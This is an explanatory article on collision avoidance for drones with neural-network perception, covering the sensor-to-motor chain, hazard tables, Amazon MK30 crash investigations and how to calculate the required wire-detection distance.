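# Collision-avoidance drones with learned perception: finding hazards, building the assurance argument and testing security in simulation

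## How a drone with learned perception avoids obstacles

Many small drones deliver parcels, inspect power lines and photograph bridges with little steering from a person. Because they fly near the ground among wires, cranes, trees and people, they need obstacle avoidance, which means detecting nearby objects and steering clear of them. Many current designs detect objects with learned perception, which is software that uses a trained neural network to turn sensor data into obstacle positions or distances. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure trains the network by adjusting the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers.

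In November 2026, CNN reported that an Amazon drone had crashed near Detroit after making a delivery and rising into a fibre-optic cable. Amazon flies nearly 6,000 drones a day by its own count, according to the same story. Before a design like this makes its first test flight, somebody has to judge whether it is safe and secure enough, which is hard to do without knowing where in the drone's system a cable can be missed or lost.

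### From a wire to the motors

A power line across a drone's route appears in a camera image as a dark streak a pixel or two wide. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, may get a few points back from the line, and radar, which uses radio waves, gets an echo. The Matrice 400, an industrial drone from DJI, carries pairs of fisheye cameras covering every direction, a rotating lidar, and radar facing six ways. According to its specifications, the forward and sideways cameras measure distance out to 21 m. The lidar detects a power line 21.6 mm thick at 35 m and the radar detects it at 50 m, but the radar's range drops to 36 m for a 12.5 mm line. At its top speed of 25 m/s, the drone covers 36 m in less than a second and a half.

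Lidar and radar measure distances directly, while a neural network estimates them from camera images. These distances are relative to the moving drone, so other software estimates the drone's position and orientation and uses them to place each reading in a map. The map is typically a three-dimensional grid whose cells are marked free, occupied or unknown. For moving objects, the software instead keeps a running estimate of each one's position and velocity. A planner searches the free cells for a path to the destination. The autopilot, often the open-source PX4 or ArduPilot, then calculates the tilt and thrust needed to follow that path around the obstacle and sets the speed of each motor.

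Each step in this chain uses the previous step's output without checking it. In *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues (2026) call avoidance that relies only on a map a single point of failure, because if the position estimate drifts or a thin obstacle is missing from the map, the planner will draw a path straight through the obstacle and the autopilot will fly it. Their software adds two layers that bypass the map and use the latest depth reading. One is a local controller that can depart from the planned path, and the other is a safety filter, a formula that changes the acceleration command at the last moment if it would bring the drone too close to something. These layers protect well against a bad map but much less against a wire that no sensor detected, because every layer needs some reading of the wire.

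### What the network puts out

Designs differ mainly in how much of the chain the network replaces.

The simplest kind of learned perception estimates depth, giving a distance for every pixel. A network matches the images from two cameras a known distance apart, and an object's shift between the two images determines its distance. *Omni-IGN* (2026) describes a drone that does this with fisheye cameras and gets usable distances even on smooth, plain cylinders, where conventional depth cameras often have missing readings.

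A single camera is cheaper and lighter, but a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same picture. Some single-camera networks therefore give only relative depth (this is nearer than that), and other software has to supply the scale. *Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Monocular Visual-Inertial Rescaling for Autonomous Aerial Navigation* (2025) gets the scale from landmarks that the drone locates using its camera and motion sensors together. Other networks learn from examples to estimate distances in metres, which works as long as the new scene resembles the examples. *AerialMetric* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested leading networks of this kind, developed mainly on street and indoor views, on pictures from drones. One of them, ZoeDepth, returned distances of about 2 m for surfaces some 200 m away.

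An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and labels it, for example as "person" or "aircraft". *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for spotting other aircraft. It compares two successive greyscale frames, after correcting for the camera's own motion, and for each candidate it outputs a centre point, a finer correction to that point, a box size, a distance, and the object's shift since the previous frame. A second, smaller network examines a crop of each candidate and discards those it classifies as not being aircraft. A tracker links the remaining detections across frames, and a safety controller adjusts the drone's speed and heading if a tracked object comes too close. A depth network can still register an unfamiliar crane as a surface at 30 m because it doesn't use categories, whereas a detector of this kind gives no information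 about objects outside its categories.

The third design is a policy, a network that goes straight from sensor data to steering. Developers usually train policies by reinforcement learning: the drone flies in simulation, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. How deep into the chain the output reaches varies a good deal:

- Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, output a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turn rate, which an off-the-shelf drone's own controller can follow.
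- The learned policy of Dharmadhikari and colleagues outputs three accelerations and a turn rate. Its input is 337 numbers, of which 320 form a coarse 16-by-20 picture of distances. It trained for about an hour on a laptop, in simulated rooms holding 25 to 70 boxes.
- *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) goes down to body rates, meaning how fast the drone should roll, pitch and yaw, on the argument that at high speed a planned path may demand a turn the aircraft cannot physically make.

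Even when a learned policy issues the commands, an ordinary flight controller turns them into motor speeds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), the policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and sent commands 30 times a second to the BetaFlight firmware.

Policies are fast and can fly well. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 real flights covering 589 m without a collision, and an 86% success rate in simulation. But policies can be difficult for a safety assessor to evaluate. A policy need not contain a list of obstacles that an engineer can compare with the scene, so after a bad turn it may be hard to tell whether the network failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and steered badly.

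Commercial drone makers publish sensor lists more readily than neural network designs. Skydio's X10 has six navigation lenses that give it an all-round view, and an onboard NVIDIA Jetson Orin processor. Skydio's older X2 combined a 3D model of its surroundings with up to nine neural networks. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone uses cameras and machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. It also has a separate monitoring computer that can hand control to a backup and send the drone home. As Amazon describes it, that computer monitors the flight control software, which is different from detecting obstacles the cameras have missed, such as a clothesline.

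### Other aircraft are a separate problem

In aviation, detect and avoid means detecting other aircraft and keeping away from them without a pilot on board to see them. A drone can have good obstacle avoidance but no detect and avoid. According to Skydio's safety guide, obstacle avoidance on its R10 covers only stationary objects, and the pilot must yield to all crewed aircraft. This can work while a person watches the sky. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the remote pilot cannot see the drone, so something else has to detect other aircraft.

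*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers that prevent collisions in crewed aviation. Airspace design and flight planning come first, then air traffic control or pilots looking out of the window, and last an automatic system for the final minute before a possible collision. On airliners, the automatic system exchanges radio signals with the other aircraft's transponder, a box that replies with that aircraft's identity and altitude. Gliders and ultralights may not carry a transponder, and they fly at the same low altitudes as drones.

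The drone must detect these aircraft with its own sensors. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) puts the range for reliable detection at under a kilometre, which leaves seconds to act. Cameras measure the other aircraft's direction well but its distance poorly; radar tends to do the reverse. With cameras, the point where the intruder will probably pass is therefore uncertain mostly along the line of sight. Steering directly away from that point worked less well than finding the plane that contains the intruder's possible positions and leaving that plane by the shortest route. In 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 of which ended in collision if the drone did nothing, this second rule prevented 955 collisions and caused 9.

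The two problems sometimes overlap. The same engineers make their drone steer sideways by default when an intruder seems to hover directly ahead, because it may be the tip of a cell tower.

### Missed, false and late detections

The most obvious failure is a missed detection, where the drone flies on as if its path were clear. Thin objects are the usual example. Skydio tells X10 pilots to stay away from wires, netting and other objects less than 1.3 cm across because the drone cannot see them. It also warns that a low sun can temporarily blind the navigation cameras.

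False alarms can also be dangerous, because dodging something that isn't there takes the drone off a route that somebody had checked, perhaps towards a real wire or into the path of another drone. Manoeuvring has its own risk, whatever set off the alert. The avoidance rule of Callari and colleagues caused 9 collisions between aircraft that would have missed each other had the drone held its course. Nuisance alerts also distract pilots and erode their trust in the system's advice, as Katz and colleagues note.

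A correct detection can also arrive too late to use. The drone has to wait for the next frame, run the network, confirm the track and then overcome its momentum to change direction, and each step adds delay. *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (2025) describes a depth network that ran at about four frames a second on the drone's own computer. At that rate, a drone flying at 10 m/s covers about 2.5 m between frames. In simulation, the policy of Dutta and colleagues crashed in 8 of 1,000 runs at a maximum speed of 1 m/s and in 110 of 1,000 at 6 m/s, though delay may not explain all of that increase.

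Designers can trade these errors against one another more easily than they can remove them. A network usually attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the designer picks the score at which the drone reacts. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Waiting for three frames to agree also reduces false alarms, but it delays the reaction by two frames. An assessor therefore learns little from a figure for one kind of error without figures for the other two.

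### Why nobody can check the network line by line

Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, works this way, using if-then rules about the predicted time and distance to the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues point out that small changes to these rules can have effects that are hard to predict, but an engineer can still read a rule and say what it is for.

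A neural network that detects power lines contains no explicit rule for recognising them. Its code consists of multiplications and additions that are much the same whether the network finds power lines, faces or tumours. Its behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Nobody can turn the requirement "detect power lines" into a full description of which arrangements of pixels are a power line in every light and against every background, so developers train the network on examples instead.

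Song and colleagues show that this behaviour comes from training. They scored networks by the share of pixels whose estimated distance fell within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. On aerial city scenes, a network named MoGe2 scored 5.1%. After further training, mostly on aerial images, it scored 89.3%, without anyone writing code specifically for rooftops. But retraining can also make a network worse at other scenes. When the researchers let retraining change every weight, the average score on one set of aerial images rose from 7.9% to 95.6%, while the score on ground-level scenes fell from 76.8% to 56.7%. A gentler retraining method avoided this loss. A reviewer could not have found the loss by reading the code, so an update that fixes one weakness puts earlier test results in doubt until someone repeats the tests.

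### Accidents and attacks

Safety deals with accidents, such as those caused by sun in the lens or a wire too thin for the sensors to resolve, while security deals with people who cause harm on purpose. They require different kinds of thinking, but a security breach can cause the same crash as an accident.

Aircraft use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their own position by radio. The DJI Matrice 400 can receive these broadcasts from up to 20 km away. Katz and colleagues explain that an airliner's system must check a report by interrogating the sender's transponder before relying on it. A delivery drone that skipped this check and dodged automatically would be vulnerable to spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a receiver false signals that it accepts as real. Someone on the ground could transmit the position of a nonexistent aircraft slightly above the drone and approaching it. The drone's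 software, working as designed, would descend to avoid the aircraft and could hit a power line that the planned route would have cleared.

The security failure was accepting the message, and the resulting hazard was an ordinary wire strike. A safety measure might have limited the damage. If the drone may leave its route by only 30 m, as in the simulations of Callari and colleagues, it stays clear of the wire as long as the route has that much clearance. But safety estimates based on rarity don't carry over to security. A safety engineer may reasonably accept a combination of signals that turns up by chance once in ten million flights, but that probability is irrelevant if an attacker can produce the combination at will.

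### How the evidence builds up

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. The stated use includes an operating domain, which is the places, speeds, weather, light and obstacles the drone is meant to handle. Skydio's limits for the X10 with its docking station amount to part of an operating domain: gusts below 45 km/h, temperatures from −20 to 45 °C, good visibility, and no flying around thin wires.

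Engineers usually start gathering evidence by running the network on recorded images for which they know the right answers, as Song and colleagues did, and counting the errors. This method is cheap and repeatable, but the drone's reactions cannot affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the drone's reactions change what its sensors receive next. Engineers usually run these tests in simulation, where a computer generates the sensor data, the drone's software responds, and a crash damages no real drone.

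In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the drone's onboard computer runs on simulated sensor data. This can reveal that a network runs fast enough on a desktop machine but too slowly on the aircraft. Kapoor and colleagues tested their aircraft detector this way before about 80 hours of flight testing. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) builds the software for the simulated and real aircraft from the same source, so that the code tested in simulation also runs in flight.

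Amazon flew the MK30 first on a tether, then in a caged area, then in the open, for 1,070 hours in all. That is a serious test campaign, but a tiny sample for measuring the risk of a collision. According to figures from Katz and colleagues, passenger jets now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. No developer can fly long enough to measure a rate that low, so a large part of the safety argument has to rest on simulation.

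## Finding the ways obstacle detection fails

A simulation can only test a drone against hazards that somebody has put into it. If nobody thinks to include a crane that goes up between two surveys of a route, even ten million simulated flights won't test whether the drone avoids one. Engineers therefore do a hazard analysis before building any tests, listing the ways a system could do harm and what prevents each of them.

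### Working backwards from the crash

The analysis begins with unsafe outcomes. The drone might hit a building, a person or another aircraft, land in the wrong place, or fall. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a standard form for reporting drone anomalies, and the headings in its *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* (2021) are a useful starting point. They include leaving the planned path, crossing a geofence (a boundary programmed into the drone), landing outside the designated area, and losing a critical component in a way that ends the flight. The headings don't specify causes, which suits this stage because one outcome usually has several possible causes.

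The analyst then traces each outcome back through the chain from the motors to the sensors. For example, a drone that has just dropped a parcel in a garden might climb into a cable overhead. The motors and autopilot probably did what the planner commanded. The planner commanded a vertical climb because the map showed free space above, or because it treated unknown cells as free. The map may have lacked the cable because the drone's position estimate had drifted and the reading was placed in the wrong cell, or because there was no reading of the cable at all. In that case, perhaps the network gave the cable's pixels the distance of the trees behind it, the cable was thinner than a pixel, or no camera pointed upwards. Each cause needs a different remedy, since retraining the network, for instance, would not help a drone that has no upward view.

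For each cause, the analyst records its effect, what protection already exists and what protection is missing. Something counts as protection only if it still works when the cause is present, so the cameras cannot count as protection against a wire they miss.

The table below does this for an imagined delivery drone. The drone follows a surveyed route about 60 m up, estimates distances with cameras and a depth network, measures its height with a downward lidar, and can land itself in an emergency. A real analysis would have many more rows and rate each one for severity and likelihood. It would also specify how far away the drone must detect a wire. A separate analysis would cover deliberate attacks.

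| Hazard | Cause | Effect | Existing protection | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin wire over a garden | Wire is narrower than a pixel or blends into the background | Drone climbs or descends into it | Satellite images of the site; emergency landing after contact | A sensor that can resolve wires; a rule to climb only through space the drone has already checked |
| Glass wall | Laser pulses pass through or bounce away; cameras pick up the reflection | Network puts the wall too far away and the drone hits it | Building outlines on the map, with a margin | A second kind of sensor, such as ultrasound at short range |
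| Low sun | Glare washes out the cameras facing it | Distances in that direction vanish or become wrong | Flying hours and routes that avoid the glare | A check on image quality that slows or stops the drone |
| Rain | Drops send laser pulses back early | Software registers an obstacle, or the ground, where there is none | Weather limits; a filter for stray returns | A different kind of height sensor that must agree before the motors stop |
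| New crane | Crane goes up after the last survey | Planned route runs through the boom | Surveys at set times; onboard cameras | Notice from building sites before a crane goes up |
| False alarm | Network mistakes a shadow or a dirty lens for an obstacle | Drone swerves off the surveyed route | Confidence threshold; limit on how far the drone may deviate | A check that the escape path is clear |
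| Two obstacles at once | Avoidance software reacts only to the more urgent one | Drone steers away from one and into the other | A map that holds both | A test of each escape against every known obstacle, including those below |
| Software update | A change to one function upsets another | Every drone with the update has the same new fault | Repeat of earlier tests; test flights | Release to a few drones first; a quick way back to the old version |

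A table like this can look complete just because the same person chose the rows and filled them in. Real accidents are a better test of completeness, and Amazon's MK30 has had enough of them to be useful. The MK30 is a six-propeller delivery drone weighing about 38 kg that takes off vertically, cruises on wings and drops its parcel from about 4 m. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, has looked into several of these crashes. It ends an investigation by publishing a "probable cause", often a single sentence.

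### Two drones that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone was coming in to land at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when its software cut power to all six propellers 66 m above the ground. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to a second MK30 at 56 m. The NTSB attributed one of the crashes to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents, reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers as it would on the ground. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update made the lidar more sensitive.

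Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reports that both drones were flying through light rain, and attributes to the NTSB the explanation that the update made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. Amazon reportedly reached a similar view, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The record that RecallCheck reproduces lists visual flying conditions, but these don't rule out rain, because visibility can be good in drizzle.

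The weather data may explain the disagreement. In its report on another accident at Pendleton two months later, the NTSB used an observation from an airport station one nautical mile away, made 20 minutes after the crash. An observation like that could miss a brief drizzle over the test range. This explanation is a guess. For now, the faulty update is an official finding and the rain is still disputed.

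The accident falls under the table's software update row and, if Bloomberg is right, under the rain row too. This is a weakness in the table, because a team could tick both rows by testing the new software in dry weather and relying on old results for rain, and still lose two aircraft. The repeat tests have to cover every row, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Amazon had left the earlier MK27's squat switches off the MK30. These were two metal prongs under the drone that pushed in when it touched the ground. The MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed, so a wrong lidar reading in mid-air could not have stopped the motors by itself. Amazon called this reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with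 another would have prevented a past accident, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the company says it now uses "multiple sensor inputs" to guard against false readings. Amazon had also found that dust near Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, cause altitude errors, so the rain row should cover dust too. The FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing in March 2025.

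None of these accounts blames a neural network. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction", but the NTSB's finding mentions only an altitude indication and a software update.

Updates have brought down other drones during testing. CHIRP (2025), a British aviation safety reporting programme, reports that a Malloy T005 was flying at an airfield in Berkshire to check an update to its flight control software when it climbed, veered left and came down on two unoccupied aircraft. A team that follows the update row will clear the test area as well as check the code.

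### The drone that avoided another drone and hit a cart

On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing the MK30's "safe contingent landing", an emergency procedure in which the drone looks for a clear spot and lands. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone over the MK30 while it hovered above the area. The MK30 detected the second drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. The MK30 then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

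The NTSB found that the probable cause was a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. Most of what is publicly known about the flight also comes from Amazon, because the NTSB did not travel to the scene. Amazon says that trials at this site are meant to push the aircraft to its limits.

This matches the "two obstacles at once" row almost exactly, and it happened even though the drone had correctly detected the aircraft above it. The report leaves open whether the drone had also detected the cart. If it hadn't, the cart may have been outside the sensors' view, or the software may have missed it. If it had, the avoidance software may have prioritized avoiding the other drone, or may have chosen a descent with too little room. Each of these problems would need a different fix, but the probable cause is consistent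 with all of them.

The table has no row for the second climb. A collision may damage a drone's sensors, bend its airframe and make its position estimate wrong, so trying to fly on can do more harm than the first impact. The analyst should add a row for what the drone does after a collision.

### Two drones and one crane

The crashes in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 show that a correct survey can still fail to protect a flight. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, gives the timeline. A mobile crane arrived at a building site at 5:30 a.m. Amazon's ground crews, who scan the surroundings from rooftops twice a day, found nothing in the way at about 6:58. Workers put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. At 9:49 an MK30, on a route planned at about 61 m, hit the boom, which reached about 60 m. A second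 MK30 hit the crane at 9:58, after the operator had stopped work and while he or she was assessing the first strike. Nobody was hurt. The air was calm and visibility was 10 miles.

What the drones did in their last seconds is less clear. The crane operator estimated that both impacts occurred at a height of 46 to 50 m, but the first drone's data end at a height of about 61 m, roughly 46 m short of the crane. According to NTSB Reports, the second drone dropped from about 61 m to about 18 m in its last four seconds of contact, which ended about 49 m beyond the crane. It may have been falling after the impact or have started descending beforehand to avoid the boom, and FLYING says the order of events is unclear. The published narratives do not include what the cameras recorded or what the software detected.

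Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon had completed an internal review by the next day. The company said it was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault, and that it had added more visual inspections to watch for cranes. But the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. As of August 2026, the NTSB's records on the two crashes were still factual reports that gave no probable cause.

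Amazon's position makes more sense if the drones relied on the rooftop scans to avoid tall objects along the route. They may then have flown as designed, and the weakness would be the gap of about five hours between scans. But CNN reported that Amazon also advertises a perception system that steers around obstacles missing from satellite images, such as trampolines and clotheslines. If Amazon meant that system to detect a crane during cruise, it is hard to see how it worked properly on both flights. Amazon's remedy was more inspections, which better fits the explanation that the drones relied on scans, though this is an inference from a press statement.

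A crash is easier to explain when the drone has no obstacle sensor. NTSB Reports (2026) describes one such case, in which a Pyka Pelican Cargo drone hit a tree while descending to land. The tree stood about 4.6 m above its neighbours, and the operator had missed it when planning the flight. The NTSB attributed the crash to the wrong obstacle height in the mission plan. The MK30 has onboard perception as well as a planned route, so a full explanation of what happened in Tolleson has to account for both.

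The timeline also shows a missing protection unrelated to detecting cranes. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03. The second left the delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes later, and flew north and then east as the first had done. The crane row should include an automatic stop to launches along a route when contact with a drone on it is lost, which would have kept the second drone on the ground.

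### Cable strikes a year apart

At about 12:45 pm on 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, climbed into an overhead internet cable after a delivery. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* describes a video in which one propeller becomes entangled, the motors shut down and the drone makes a controlled descent. "This was not a crash," an Amazon spokesperson said. Amazon said the drone clipped a thin cable and then performed a safe contingent landing as designed. The company reported the strike to the authorities and paid to repair the cable. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not, because it classed the strike as a "non-action event".

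The Huntington Woods crash near Detroit, on 20 November 2026, began in much the same way. Jim Brennan, whose household had ordered the parcel, says in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* that he saw the drone rising directly beneath a wire and realised it would hit. The drone lost a propeller and ended up pinned between a neighbour's garage roof and an electric cable. The FAA confirmed in a preliminary notice, quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, that the drone struck a fibre cable and a garage and became entangled in power lines during takeoff. Amazon first said that the drone had landed "on a resident's shed", with no injuries, and that such incidents were extremely rare. The NTSB was at first undecided about investigating, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion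 Plans* lists both the NTSB and the FAA as investigating.

Investigators have confirmed that the drones hit cables, but not why they did. Both strikes most obviously belong in the thin wire row. The Huntington Woods strike might also belong under low sun, since it happened shortly before 4:30 pm in late November, when the sun in Michigan is near the horizon. However, nobody has reported glare, and the Waco strike happened in the middle of the day.

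Poor maps are another possible cause. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, including Amazon's, said in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that some locations "aren't mapped well enough". He suggested more detection on the aircraft. He was speaking about the industry in general, not reporting findings from the investigation.

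Both drones had come down into the garden without hitting the cable. An analyst would want to know whether each climbed along a different path from its descent, or had narrowly missed the cable on the way down. If the paths differed, a rule that makes the drone retrace its descent might have prevented the strike. If the drone had narrowly missed the cable, that rule would offer little protection, because a gust could push the drone into the cable on the way back up.

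The emergency landing, which the table lists as an existing protection, seems to have worked in Waco. In Huntington Woods, the drone lost a propeller and could not get clear. Amazon's background statement in CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* lists other safeguards, including six motors and two independent software systems for navigation. Spare motors help when one motor fails, but less when a cable is wrapped around a propeller. Two navigation systems can cover for each other's software faults, but both will miss the same wire if they share cameras, and Amazon has not said whether they do.

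Some MK30 accidents don't fit any row yet. FLYING mentions two drones that collided in September 2024 while Amazon was testing how they coped with an engine failure. On 4 February 2026, an MK30 hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. A witness in AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* described it moving slowly towards the wall. A week later, UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas* reported that the cause was unknown. Glass, glare or a position error could each cause such a crash, so the analyst should leave it unassigned until Amazon or the investigators explain it.

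### Why identical drones fail together

In December 2024 and again in Tolleson, a second drone crashed within minutes of the first. Even if each drone rarely fails, two failing together is very bad luck only if their failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure does not change the probability that the other will fail.

The general rule for two drones approaching the same crane is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

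Suppose that a drone fails to detect one crane in 100 on average. If the misses are independent, the second factor is also 1/100, and both drones miss one crane in 10,000. Now suppose that one crane in 100 has a shape or colour that the network never detects, and that the network always detects the others. A test would give the same average miss rate, but the second drone now misses every crane that the first one misses. The second factor is therefore 1, both drones miss one crane in 100, and the risk of a double crash is a hundred times higher.

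Real drones fall somewhere between these two cases, and identical ones may be close to the second. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image. Two drones with the same software that approach a crane from the same direction, in the same light, receive very similar images. They may also share a map, a survey and a launch schedule. When several systems fail because of something they share, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The December 2024 drones shared a faulty update, and the Tolleson drones shared at least the morning scan, whatever their onboard perception did.

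Common causes can affect far more than two aircraft. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on a December 2024 light show in Orlando describes many drones of one model losing control and descending rapidly. One of them seriously injured a child.

A team can look for this problem by checking whether the misses in its test results cluster, since a hundred misses of one crane are a different problem from a hundred misses spread over a hundred cranes. Even for a single drone, thirty camera frames of a crane do not give the network thirty independent chances to detect it, because whatever hides the crane in one frame probably hides it in the next.

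Adding more of the same equipment does little to prevent failures with a common cause. A different kind of sensor can help, since rain that disrupts a lidar will not trigger a squat switch. Releasing an update to a few drones first limits how many can fail before anyone notices, and a launch hold stops the next drone from repeating the last one's flight.

### What accident records leave out

An engineer repairing a detection system needs the camera images, the network's outputs, the map and the commands to the autopilot, all with matching times. Published accident records rarely contain these. The Tolleson narratives give positions and altitudes, which are enough to reconstruct the routes but not to tell whether the software detected the crane. Amazon may well have better logs, but outsiders have only the company's conclusion that the technology was not at fault.

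Many events never reach an investigator. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report serious injuries and property damage above $500, not counting damage to the drone. A drone can therefore clip a branch and fly home damaged, or swerve because of a false alarm, without the operator having to report it. Even the number of crashes can be in dispute. People familiar with Amazon's programme told WXYZ that the Huntington Woods crash was not the first in Michigan, but Amazon denies any earlier ones.

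Analysts also cannot use the accidents to calculate a failure rate for each hazard. Amazon says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of parcels in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how rarely a delivery ends in a publicised crash. But to estimate how often an MK30 misses a cable, an analyst would need to know how many cables the drones came close to, and Amazon has not published that figure. Without it, the drones might hit a cable once in a hundred close encounters or once in a hundred thousand.

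For the same reason, an analyst should not delete a row because no accident matches it. No investigator has linked an MK30 crash to glass, but that may be because the drones seldom fly near it. An operator who plans deliveries among glass-fronted offices would still have to test that case before the first flight.

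## Setting the required detection performance

No test can confirm that a drone will never collide, since a thousand safe flights don't rule out a crash on the next one. Engineers therefore set requirements they can test, such as how far away the drone must detect an object and how often it may miss one. Regulators and standards bodies have published targets for avoiding crewed aircraft, but developers mostly have to work out their own for wires and cranes.

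### How far away a drone must detect a wire

A drone flying towards a wire covers ground at full speed until it has detected the wire and begun to brake. Then it slows down, over a distance that grows with the square of its speed. The required detection distance is the sum of these two stretches and a margin:

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the speed, t the delay, a the braking rate and m the margin. The margin covers gusts, errors in the estimated distance, and the space between the camera and the outermost propeller.

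Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs a 3 m margin. It covers 4.5 m during the delay and 18.75 m while braking, so it must detect the wire about 26 m away.

Whether a camera can do this depends partly on how many pixels the wire covers. Suppose the image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees. Half of it is 960 pixels wide and spans 45 degrees, an angle whose tangent is 1, so an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres covers about 960 × w/d pixels near the centre. A cable 10 mm thick covers about 0.4 pixel at 26 m, and it covers a whole pixel only once the drone is within 9.6 m. Putting 9.6 m into the stopping formula gives a speed of about 7 m/s, less than half the speed in the example.

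| Speed | Required detection distance | Width of a 10 mm cable at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 4.7 m | 2.1 pixels |
| 7 m/s | 9.2 m | 1.0 pixel |
| 10 m/s | 14.3 m | 0.7 pixel |
| 15 m/s | 26.3 m | 0.4 pixel |
| 25 m/s | 62.6 m | 0.15 pixel |

One pixel is only a rough benchmark. A cable narrower than a pixel still darkens the pixels it crosses, and a long row of slightly dark pixels may stand out against a clear sky, though probably not against trees. But a network could also need more than one pixel. If it needs two, the safe speed falls to about 3 m/s. If it needs three, the safe speed falls to 0.6 m/s, because the cable doesn't cover three pixels until it is 3.2 m away and the margin takes up 3 m of that. A developer has to measure how far away the network detects thin cables against different backgrounds, because that distance can't be worked out from the camera's resolution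 alone.

The other inputs need the same care. If the software waited for three frames to agree, the depth network described earlier, which ran at four frames a second, would take at least half a second to get from the first frame to the third. That is longer than the whole delay in the example, and every extra half second at 15 m/s adds 7.5 m to the required distance. If a tailwind or a heavy parcel halved the braking rate, the required distance would rise from 26 m to 45 m. The values in the formula should therefore be the worst the operating domain allows, which may be much worse than those on a calm test day.

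For the cable strikes in Waco and Huntington Woods, the formula suggests that resolution matters less than whether any camera faces upwards and whether the network has learned what a cable looks like from below. Both drones were climbing after a delivery. At an assumed climb rate of 3 m/s, the drone needs less than 5 m of warning, and at that distance an upward-facing camera like the one in the example would show a 10 mm cable about two pixels wide.

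The formula also assumes that the drone can stop. A drone that cruises on wings, like the MK30, has to turn or climb instead, so the developer must calculate the distance from its turning circle or climb rate.

### When the camera cannot detect the wire in time

Slowing down is the simplest remedy. It adds little flight time over the last few metres of a delivery, but halving the speed of a long cruise doubles its duration and drains the battery.

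A better sensor lets the drone keep its speed. If the same 1,920 pixels covered only 30 degrees, the cable would be about 1.4 pixels wide at 26 m, but the drone would need three such cameras to cover the original view. According to DJI, the Matrice 400's radar detects a 12.5 mm line at 36 m, which would allow about 18 m/s with the delay, braking and margin assumed here. At that drone's top speed of 25 m/s, the same assumptions require detection at 63 m, well beyond the radar's range for a line that thin.

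The drone doesn't have to detect a wire that is already on its map if the map is current and the drone knows its own position. The margin must then allow for errors in both the map and the position. Mapping main power lines is reasonable, but the cable from a pole to a house may not be on any map until someone visits the property.

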